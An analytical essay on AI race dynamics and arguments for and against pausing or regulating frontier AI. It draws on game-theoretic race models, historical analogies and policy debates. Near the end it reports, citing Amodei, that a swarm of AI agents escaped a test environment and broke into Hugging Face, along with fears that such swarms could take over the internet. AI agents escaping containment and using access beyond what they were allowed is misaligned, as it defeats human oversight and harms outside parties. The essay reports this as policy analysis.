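The illustration treats the danger as fixed, although the racers partly create it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much safety competitors would give up. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

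Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cost is an extra risk *ε* of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

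*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If there are two teams with half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. In the earlier illustration, a rival's victory is worth 40 percent of one's own, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.6 and a 17 percent chance of disaster.

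More surprisingly, the danger grows when the teams know more about their capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25 percent if neither team knows any capabilities, 50 percent if each knows only its own, and about 52 percent if each also knows the other's. A leader who can see a competitor close behind has to give up safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs, so openness may help countries that are trying to stop racing, but harm those that still are.

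The model doesn't let anyone stay out of the race, so it can't show whether a country should enter one. But it does undermine the idea that a country can decide to race and then separately decide to be careful, because in the model hostility and a close competitor push even a cautious team towards taking risks.

### What the winner would get

Katzke and Futerman accept the race argument's assumptions and show where they lead. They suppose that the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished.

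The United States could avoid that risk in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security against spies doesn't solve the problem, because a China that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to attack it.

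One objection to racing is that winning helps a country only if it can control the AI it builds. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so a decisive and lasting advantage would require a sudden leap in ability. But a sudden leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this could destroy the democracy that an American project was supposed to defend.

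They also say that states will prefer mutual restraint if the chance of such disasters is merely "non-negligible". This doesn't seem to follow, since a 10 percent risk left the countries in the illustration in a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion also assumes that states want security and not conquest. If a country values its own dominance no more than mutual restraint, racing alone is worth 80(1 − *q*) to it, which is less than the 80 from mutual restraint whenever there is any risk. But as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the Trump administration says that it wants "global AI dominance".

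The triple risk in their title is that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to an attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nuclear powers have strong reasons not to bomb each other's data centres. This could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

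Rendall and colleagues find Aschenbrenner's plan unclear on its most important point, which is how the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking an attack and then either frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it with acceptable losses. The plan also assumes that an American government would use its lead to make AI safe, and they see little sign that the present one would.

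Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner's advantage would last. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and another government could probably steal its best model first. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five means resisting the most capable states. They admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI may also improve security. But doubts about dominance still weaken the case for racing, because they reduce both the value of winning and the fear of losing.

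Besides racing or waiting, a country could threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, and so deter everyone from trying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether this would be safer than a race. A government that wrongly believed a data centre was training such a system might fire missiles at it.

### Leaders who don't believe in the danger

Supporters of racing have a good reply to this. Countries act on what their leaders believe, and few leaders seem to believe the risk is close to 30 percent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If China's leaders are equally unworried, they will race even if racing is foolish, and the United States has to plan for that.

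Suppose Washington believes the middle case, with risks of 30 and 25 percent, while Beijing thinks the risks are 20 and 10 percent. For Beijing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. Washington would have preferred mutual restraint, but since Beijing will race, Washington gets 49 by racing and only 30 by holding back, so it should race too. If Washington thought the risks were 60 and 25 percent, it should hold back even if it were certain Beijing would race.

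The reply therefore works for someone who thinks the danger is moderate, but not for someone who thinks it is very high. Yet it also gives the first person a reason to persuade leaders of the danger, because the leaders' disbelief makes the race necessary.

Leaders' beliefs may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A few days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that AI could threaten human survival if it began to improve itself rapidly. This doesn't mean either government will slow down. China's account of the meeting gives little detail, and the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for a slowdown.

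Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think this certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same.

### The German bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the previous December, and the German army started a research programme soon after the war began.

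By early 1942, however, the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists kept working towards a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Manhattan Project began that summer and eventually employed more than 100,000 people. The American effort to beat Germany became a huge industrial project only after Germany had given up on building a bomb.

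In early 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory. He hated the idea of the bomb but believed that only an Allied one could deter Hitler from using his. He later recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in 1944, the head of the British team told Rotblat that Germany had abandoned its bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

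Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test, but work on the bomb continued. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

The scientists who started the Manhattan Project were probably right to do so. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified a race. Continuing the project almost unchanged after that threat had gone is harder to defend.

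The project also encouraged the Soviet Union to race. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. Soviet spies then obtained the American design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. American officials misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s, when they feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961, satellite photographs showed only a handful.

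### Is China racing?

China's main plan for AI, the "AI+" initiative of 2025, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, the initiative aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

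Chinese companies also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and wide adoption.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, states the conclusion most bluntly in the title of his article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. The article contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

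Some Americans have profited from the claim that China is racing. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. These interests are a reason to check the claim.

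But Chinese companies appear to want more than wide adoption. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American work on AI that improves itself. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

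The Chinese government has sent mixed signals. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that in October 2026 it issued guidelines calling for both faster breakthroughs in important technologies and emergency systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Mint's opinion column *AI race* notes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", but that an official safety framework warns of AI's "self-accelerating trend". The column also quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" for themselves.

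Most likely, China's companies are chasing the American leaders while its government concentrates on putting AI to use. Public documents can't rule out a secret state project, though one large enough to matter would be hard to hide. China might also change course quickly. Aschenbrenner compares it to Google, which looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was a serious competitor within eighteen months.

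A country three months behind the United States would not necessarily reach superintelligence three months after the United States stopped. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can copy published methods and train its models on the leader's outputs. If the leader stopped, the follower would have to find the remaining steps itself.

American policy may also influence what China does. When the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in AI in July 2025, an American researcher was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. That is only one person's opinion, but it fits a trust dilemma, in which each side looks for signs that the other has decided to race.

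How much this evidence should matter to an American government depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. If it puts the risk at 30 percent, as in the illustration, it would have to be about 79 percent sure that China would hold back too, and nothing China has said or done justifies that much confidence. If it puts the risk at 55 percent, it would need to be only 23 percent sure, which seems reasonable on the present evidence.

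## "Regulation would make it worse"

Safety rules sometimes leave people less safe, and some opponents of AI regulation expect it to do the same. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of objection the perversity thesis. Someone who accepts the darkest forecasts about AI can still raise it, and the darker the forecast, the more reason they have to oppose a rule they expect to add to the danger.

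Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) is an early statement of the case. Belrose, an AI researcher, distinguishes an ideal pause, imposed by magic, from the pause that governments would probably adopt. An ideal pause would bind every capable country, but Belrose expected a real one to leave out several countries, place no limits on chips and end abruptly.

A rule backfires only if it makes catastrophe more likely, so a rule that achieves nothing hasn't backfired. Critics of a pause often list ways it could fail alongside ways it could do harm, but only the potential harms support the claim that it would backfire.

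### Work that moves to less careful places

Belrose predicted that if Western countries paused, illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad, the least cautious researchers would join foreign companies, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. This work would probably be less careful than the work it replaced.

Whether the rule then does harm depends on how much work moves. Suppose AI work carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe without a rule and 6 percent where the rule applies, while displaced work carries 15 percent. If a share *m* of the work moves, the average risk in percent is

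6(1 − *m*) + 15*m* = 6 + 9*m*.

This reaches 10 when *m* is 4/9, so the rule backfires only if more than about 44 percent of the work moves. The figures are invented, and the threshold changes a good deal with them:

| Risk where the rule applies | Risk of displaced work | Share that must move for the rule to backfire |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15% | 44% |
| 6% | 30% | 17% |
| 9% | 15% | 17% |
| 0% | 15% | 67% |

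If the same amount of work moves elsewhere, a weak rule (the third row) backfires more easily than a complete local ban (the last row). In practice, though, a ban would drive out more work. The worst design is a rule that is expensive to obey and barely reduces the risk.

Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, where a carbon price can push steel and cement production abroad. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found that emissions elsewhere typically rose by 5 to 25 percent of the amount cut at home, with an average of 14 percent. AI development may be easier to move than steel production, because researchers can work remotely and a trained model is a file. But data centres are hard to move, and some rules apply based on where a company sells. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that sell in the EU wherever they train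 their models, so a company can avoid it only by not selling there.

Averages can also mislead, because one superintelligence built in one country may be enough for a catastrophe. *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht's spring 2026 essay addressed to people who already fear catastrophe, argues that a single country outside a treaty could become a haven for computing power and talent. If all the work eventually went there, the rule in the example would have replaced a 10 percent risk with a later 15 percent risk. At the earlier illustrative rate of one percentage point a year, the rule would lower the risk only if it gained more than five years.

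Leicht criticises a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 to halt the building of data centres in the United States. A reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, and the discussion below it point out that the bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws, which would make it much harder to equip data centres there. Leicht answers that existing chips could still accumulate abroad and that supply chains would move in time. Both sides seem right, and together their points suggest that a unilateral halt could delay AI development by some years but probably not decades.

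American critics mostly have China in mind as the refuge from regulation, but Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, doubts it would be one. In a late-2025 debate with Dean Ball, reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he argued that the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. His evidence included a story he had heard from Elon Musk about a meeting with Chinese officials, which is weak support for such an important prediction.

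### Chips and ideas that pile up

A pause on training new models doesn't stop engineers from improving chips. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. Companies would use all of that extra computing power when the pause ended, and AI might advance suddenly. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang.

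Better chips matter much less after a short pause than after a long one. They would offer about 32 percent more computing power per dollar after one year and four times as much after five. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind leading models had been growing four- to fivefold every year, so the industry is used to much larger increases than 32 percent. Stockpiled chips, unspent money and unpublished algorithms could make the jump after a pause considerably larger.

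Developers coming out of a pause would probably at best catch up to where they would have been without it. So the overhang argument also depends on the premise that reaching a given level of ability suddenly is more dangerous than reaching it gradually some years sooner. Belrose believes this because when each system is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can find mistakes, fix them, and use the older systems to help check the newer ones. A sudden leap removes these opportunities, and Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such leaps.

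*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that the overhang hardly matters, because progress will speed up far more when AI systems take over AI research from people. If so, a sudden leap is likely with or without a pause, and a pause at least delays it. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a large stock of chips would make the leap even more sudden.

The overhang also depends on what a government restricts. If it bans training runs but lets companies keep buying chips, their stock of chips grows every month. A ban on new data centres would limit that stock, though chip designs would keep improving. Stopping the manufacture of advanced chips would prevent most of the hardware overhang, so any remaining overhang would come mainly from better algorithms.

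### Safety research without the newest models

Alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems. Belrose fears that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, with results similar to those before 2020. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked mainly on theory, much of which Belrose considers useless or misleading. A law could exempt safety research, but Belrose thinks this research is almost inseparable from making AI more capable, so officials would have to approve experiments one by one.

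Part of this argument is out of date, because a pause today would leave researchers with models far stronger than GPT-4 and plenty of bad behaviour in them to study. The general point still holds, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument more precise. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent but have not yet deployed it, because they could study the actual system and use its abilities to help with safety work. He imagines very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then roughly a year of fast progress, several years at an ordinary pace, and very little after that. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years just before full deployment.

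This favours a late pause over an early one. But a late pause requires somebody to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use up its lead by pausing, but adds that it is unclear who leads now and that any lead is a few months.

The windfall also depends on researchers being able to recognise a dangerous system. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, left partly because he thought safety tests were too immature and gave false assurance. He thinks problems such as giving a system the right goals and understanding its decisions could take decades to solve. In Bostrom's own model, tests usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A company that passed such a test could easily launch a system it should have held back.

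### Surveillance and concentrated power

Krueger now runs Evitable, a group that wants to end the race to superintelligence. He proposes getting rid of giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and the most advanced ways of making those chips. Mattila interviewed him in 2026 in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* and objected that this would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. Mattila argued that such controls would violate the spirit of American free-speech law because AI systems are code, and that politically connected firms would gain at everyone else's expense.

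Haldar puts the argument more bluntly in the blog post *AI doomers will doom us*, predicting that enforcement would end in a police state. Because people could train a dangerous system on ordinary processors, Haldar argues, officials would have to inspect all computing, ban encryption and watch for anyone using a lot of electricity.

Krueger answers that his plan would need less surveillance than the milder alternatives. Mattila had suggested allowing powerful AI but forbidding it to control money or make certain decisions. Enforcing that would require checking what everyone does with software that can run on a personal computer. Krueger's plan to remove the chips would mean dealing with a few manufacturers and some very large buildings, and people would keep their phones and laptops.

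That is a good answer for the near future, but it gets weaker the longer a ban lasts. If building superintelligence takes 100,000 advanced chips today, and chips keep improving at the rate Belrose cites, the same project will need 6,250 in ten years. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every year, it will need about six. Inspectors can find 100,000 chips in a data centre, but they would have to search offices and homes to find six. A ban lasting decades must therefore also stop progress in chips and algorithms, or rely on the kind of surveillance that Haldar describes.

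Belrose thinks a worldwide ban would do more harm than good even if governments could agree on one, because the institutions enforcing it might become a permanent global tyranny. If a treaty lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe from 30 percent to 15, and lasting tyranny were equally bad, the treaty would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of tyranny by about 15 points. Belrose doesn't estimate that increase, and 15 points is a lot for a treaty that governments could abandon if enforcement became intolerable. Uncontrolled AI could also produce a tyranny, so only the net increase in that risk counts against the treaty.

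Ball argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would need an exception for some approved group. He worries that this would give the group a monopoly, perhaps run by a cartel of governments, over the most powerful technology in the world. Bostrom adds that if a national ban exempted military work, AI development could move out of public view and towards weapons. An international ban with inspections could close the military exemption, but the monopoly Ball describes would remain for as long as anyone was working towards superintelligence.

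### Rules that protect the powerful

Tegmark and Ball were debating a statement that Tegmark's institute published in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, first objected that no statute could define superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 AI will have largely solved mathematics and will be better than any person at law and programming, and he thinks such AI need not be dangerous. A law broad enough to cover superintelligence might also ban it.

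Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a system will not cause certain harms, as it already does for medicines and nuclear reactors. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Regulators prevent such disasters by demanding trials of every new drug, and don't need a separate ban on each possible defect. (He said the drug had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The true number was around 10,000, nearly all in other countries, because the American regulator had refused to approve it. The real history suits his argument better.)

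Ball's main worry about such licensing is that the many established businesses and professions threatened by AI would lobby the regulator to add their own conditions, such as proof that a new model will not put anyone out of work. The licence would then become a "cudgel" against useful technology. Koopman and Frazier make a similar complaint about the Sanders bill in *The problem with pausing data centers*. They think it would ration progress through politics.

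There is some evidence from a neighbouring field that rules can favour large firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

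However, a more concentrated market is not necessarily more dangerous. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster was more likely with five hostile teams than with two. If licensing drove out small AI companies, customers might pay more, but the race might become slightly safer. Regulatory capture makes a catastrophe more likely only if the favoured companies also persuade the regulator to weaken the safety rules, or if paperwork replaces real safety work.

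Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with the largest risks, because a company that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it paid for the damage. He supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, after opposing a broader bill the year before. He changed his mind because OpenAI's o1, a model that could reason step by step, made AI-assisted attacks seem more plausible to him.

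Ball prefers standards that grow out of experience with a technology, as they did for cars. Tegmark thinks that method fails once a single mistake could be the last. Much of their disagreement is about how great the danger is. Ball put his P(doom) at 0.01 percent, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot, while Tegmark put his above 90 percent if AI remains unregulated. Ball therefore isn't an example of someone who accepts the danger but rejects action, though someone who shares Tegmark's fears can still use Ball's arguments about licensing.

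### What delay costs

A rule can also do harm by delaying cures, even if it doesn't make catastrophe more likely. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, when refusing it is also dangerous.

His simplest calculation supposes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's annual chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old today. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 now. If the only choice is between launching it immediately and never launching it, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

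(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also wait, and Bostrom works out for how long. Let *h* be the annual chance of dying now, *h′* the chance after a successful launch, and *k* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

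(*h* − *h′*) / (*h* + *k*).

He sets *h* at 1/40 and *h′* at 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and the limit is about 19 percent. People should then wait only eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and about nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

But an *h* of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which is about three times the true rate. Sixty-two million of the world's some 8 billion people die each year, or less than 0.8 percent, because the population is fairly young. With an *h* of 0.85 percent, which allows for today's population growing a little older, the limit falls to about 7 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent rises from eight months to about ten years.

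The wait shortens again, to about two years, if life after superintelligence would be twice as good and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. So the model supports the general idea that delay has a downside, but it is of little use for deciding how much delay is too much.

People of different ages would also choose differently. By Bostrom's formula, an 80-year-old with a 5 percent annual chance of dying should accept a risk of up to about 32 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so should wait for now, as long as safety keeps improving. The heart patient in the analogy risks only his own life, but whoever launches a superintelligence makes the choice for everyone.

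In his new analysis, Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today. He showed in 2003 that if possible future generations count too, even very long delays can be right when they lower the risk of extinction. He also says the new analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

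### When carefulness is worth enforcing

Even a rule that everyone obeys can do more harm than good if the risk is low enough. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when this happens. In the model, developers compete for a large prize. A careful developer works at speed 1, while a careless one works at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

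When the prize is near, two evenly matched developers finish *s* times as fast if both are careless as they would if both were careful, but each then keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*. Carelessness therefore multiplies their average payoff by *s*(1 − *p*). If *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, both do better when both are careful.

Careful behaviour doesn't necessarily spread at that point, because a careless developer beats a careful one to the whole prize. Measured in half-prizes, a careful developer gets 1 against another careful developer and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 1. A careless developer gets 2*s*(1 − *p*) against a careful one and *s*(1 − *p*) against another careless one, for a total of 3*s*(1 − *p*). If developers copy whoever does best, carefulness tends to win only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *p* is between the two limits, all developers would gain from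 a rule that made them careful.

| Speed of careless work (*s*) | A safety rule lowers payoffs | A safety rule raises payoffs | Developers are careful without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | *p* below 9% | 9% to 70% | above 70% |
| 1.5 | below 33% | 33% to 78% | above 78% |
| 3 | below 67% | 67% to 89% | above 89% |

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same limits to identify when a race needs no regulation. With more than two developers, a rule helps over a wider range, and there may be no level of risk at which developers choose to be careful on their own. If the prize is far away, developers may instead be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues find that encouraging them to take risks would sometimes raise payoffs.

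This model gives little support to people who reject regulation while expecting catastrophe, because it counts only the developers' payoffs. On those payoffs, at *s* = 1.5, a safety rule helps only if each careless developer's chance of disaster is above 33 percent, so an opponent of regulation could cite the model even when that chance is 30 percent. If outsiders also lose nine times as much as the developer in every disaster, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. It falls much further if a disaster could kill everyone.

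### Bad rules and campaigns for good ones

Most of the backfire claims count against particular rules, and a change that answers one of them often makes another worse.

| Claim | Strongest against | Weakest against |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves elsewhere | A costly rule in one country | A treaty that covers every capable country |
| Chips and ideas pile up | A temporary ban on training runs | A limit on making advanced chips |
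| Safety research suffers | An early ban on stronger models | A pause just before deployment |
| Enforcement concentrates power | A worldwide ban lasting decades | A law that requires companies to publish safety plans |
| Established firms capture the rules | A licensing system with wide discretion | A uniform limit with no exceptions |
| Delay costs lives | A long ban on all advanced AI | A rule that spares medical tools |

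A treaty that leaves developers no unregulated country to move to must apply in every country that can build AI, so it needs the most enforcement. A law that only requires companies to publish safety plans largely avoids these problems, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

Three of the claims apply to every binding rule to some extent. Any rule that works by slowing AI delays some of its benefits, and every rule needs officials with the power to enforce it, who will attract lobbyists. But these effects can be large or small, and a modest rule may have very little of all three, so their existence doesn't show that a rule does more harm than good.

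Leicht argues that the case against bad rules also applies to campaigning for any pause, because he expects that even people who want a good pause would help bring about a bad one. The coalition behind the Sanders bill includes people who worry about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and only some of them fear extinction. With elections approaching, he expects politicians to pass a domestic moratorium, claim a victory and leave the treaty for later.

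Suppose a successful campaign has a probability *g* of producing a treaty that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 points, and otherwise produces a moratorium that raises it by 3 points. The campaign reduces the risk on average if 10*g* is more than 3(1 − *g*), which is true when *g* is above about 23 percent.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* expects *g* to be high, because politicians would be unlikely to agree to anything so drastic unless they understood the danger, and the national security establishment would insist on including other countries. Leicht finds this too convenient, because it requires security officials who are strong enough to delay a popular law until a treaty is ready, yet don't block it entirely.

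Both sides agree that a movement against AI will exist whatever safety campaigners do, so the 23 percent matters less than it seems to. Suppose the movement will succeed anyway, and the campaigners raise *g* from 10 percent to 20 by joining it. On these figures, the movement would still do harm on average, but it would add 0.4 points of risk instead of 1.7, so the campaigners would be right to join. Joining would be a mistake if their main effect were to help a bad bill pass. Bostrom adds that even if no bill passes, people who call for a pause too early may find nobody listening when one is needed.

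Leicht's own plan starts with transparency laws and whistleblower protection, then adds independent audits, and ends with narrow measures against whatever problems the auditors find. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* raises the possibility that the auditors find the next system too dangerous to build. Leicht doesn't specify the final measures, but in that case they would have to include a halt, and governments would still need an answer to displacement and enforcement.

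## "We would slow down if the others did"

A treaty that covered every capable developer would prevent AI work from moving elsewhere, and several heads of AI companies say they would support slowing down together. This conditional willingness to slow down or stop if others do is weaker than a commitment, because someone who holds it can keep building at full speed as long as anyone else does.

Nobody can consistently say they would slow down if the others did and also claim that superintelligence is inevitable. If every company and government able to build it would stop on condition that the rest stopped, an agreement among them would prevent it, so it would be false that someone will build it whatever anyone decides. A person who is willing to stop on that condition can still predict that there will be no agreement, but that is a forecast about whether the parties will trust each other and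 reach a deal.

If every company would slow down provided the others did, each still needs assurance that the others will, as in the trust dilemma. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only when every company has signed. A company that signs gives up almost nothing if the others refuse, so one that won't sign probably doesn't mean its offer to slow down, or means something narrower by it. But such pledges can stall. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several still have not.

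### What changed Dario Amodei's mind

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has explained his reasons at greater length than his rivals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He thought AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. If one company didn't build it, he argued, others would do so nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought nobody could force those countries to stop, and he didn't see how anyone could persuade them.

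That one passage contains the inevitability claim, the replacement argument and the race argument. Earlier in the essay, he objects to people who believe doom is inevitable, partly because the belief is self-fulfilling. His forecast that nobody can persuade China could also be self-fulfilling, if it keeps people from trying.

Even then, he thought "a slight moderation" was possible. Democracies could deny their rivals chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. At Davos the same month, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), he said that "we can't" slow down because adversaries were building AI at a similar pace. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the same panel that a slowdown "would require some coordination".

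By June, Anthropic was saying that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes its condition that several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, would have to agree. If one laboratory paused alone, the company said, that would only change which one was in the lead.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm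 could take over the entire internet.

He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. He now calls current models a "gold mine" of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

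1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

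He said he changed his mind because he had come to think that the danger was nearer and that the time gained by slowing down would be more useful. Neither reason concerns rivals. In January, he had said slowing down was impossible because others would continue, and by September he had not found a way to stop them. The competition he had called decisive apparently left more room to slow down than he had suggested, at least when he had a stronger reason to do so.

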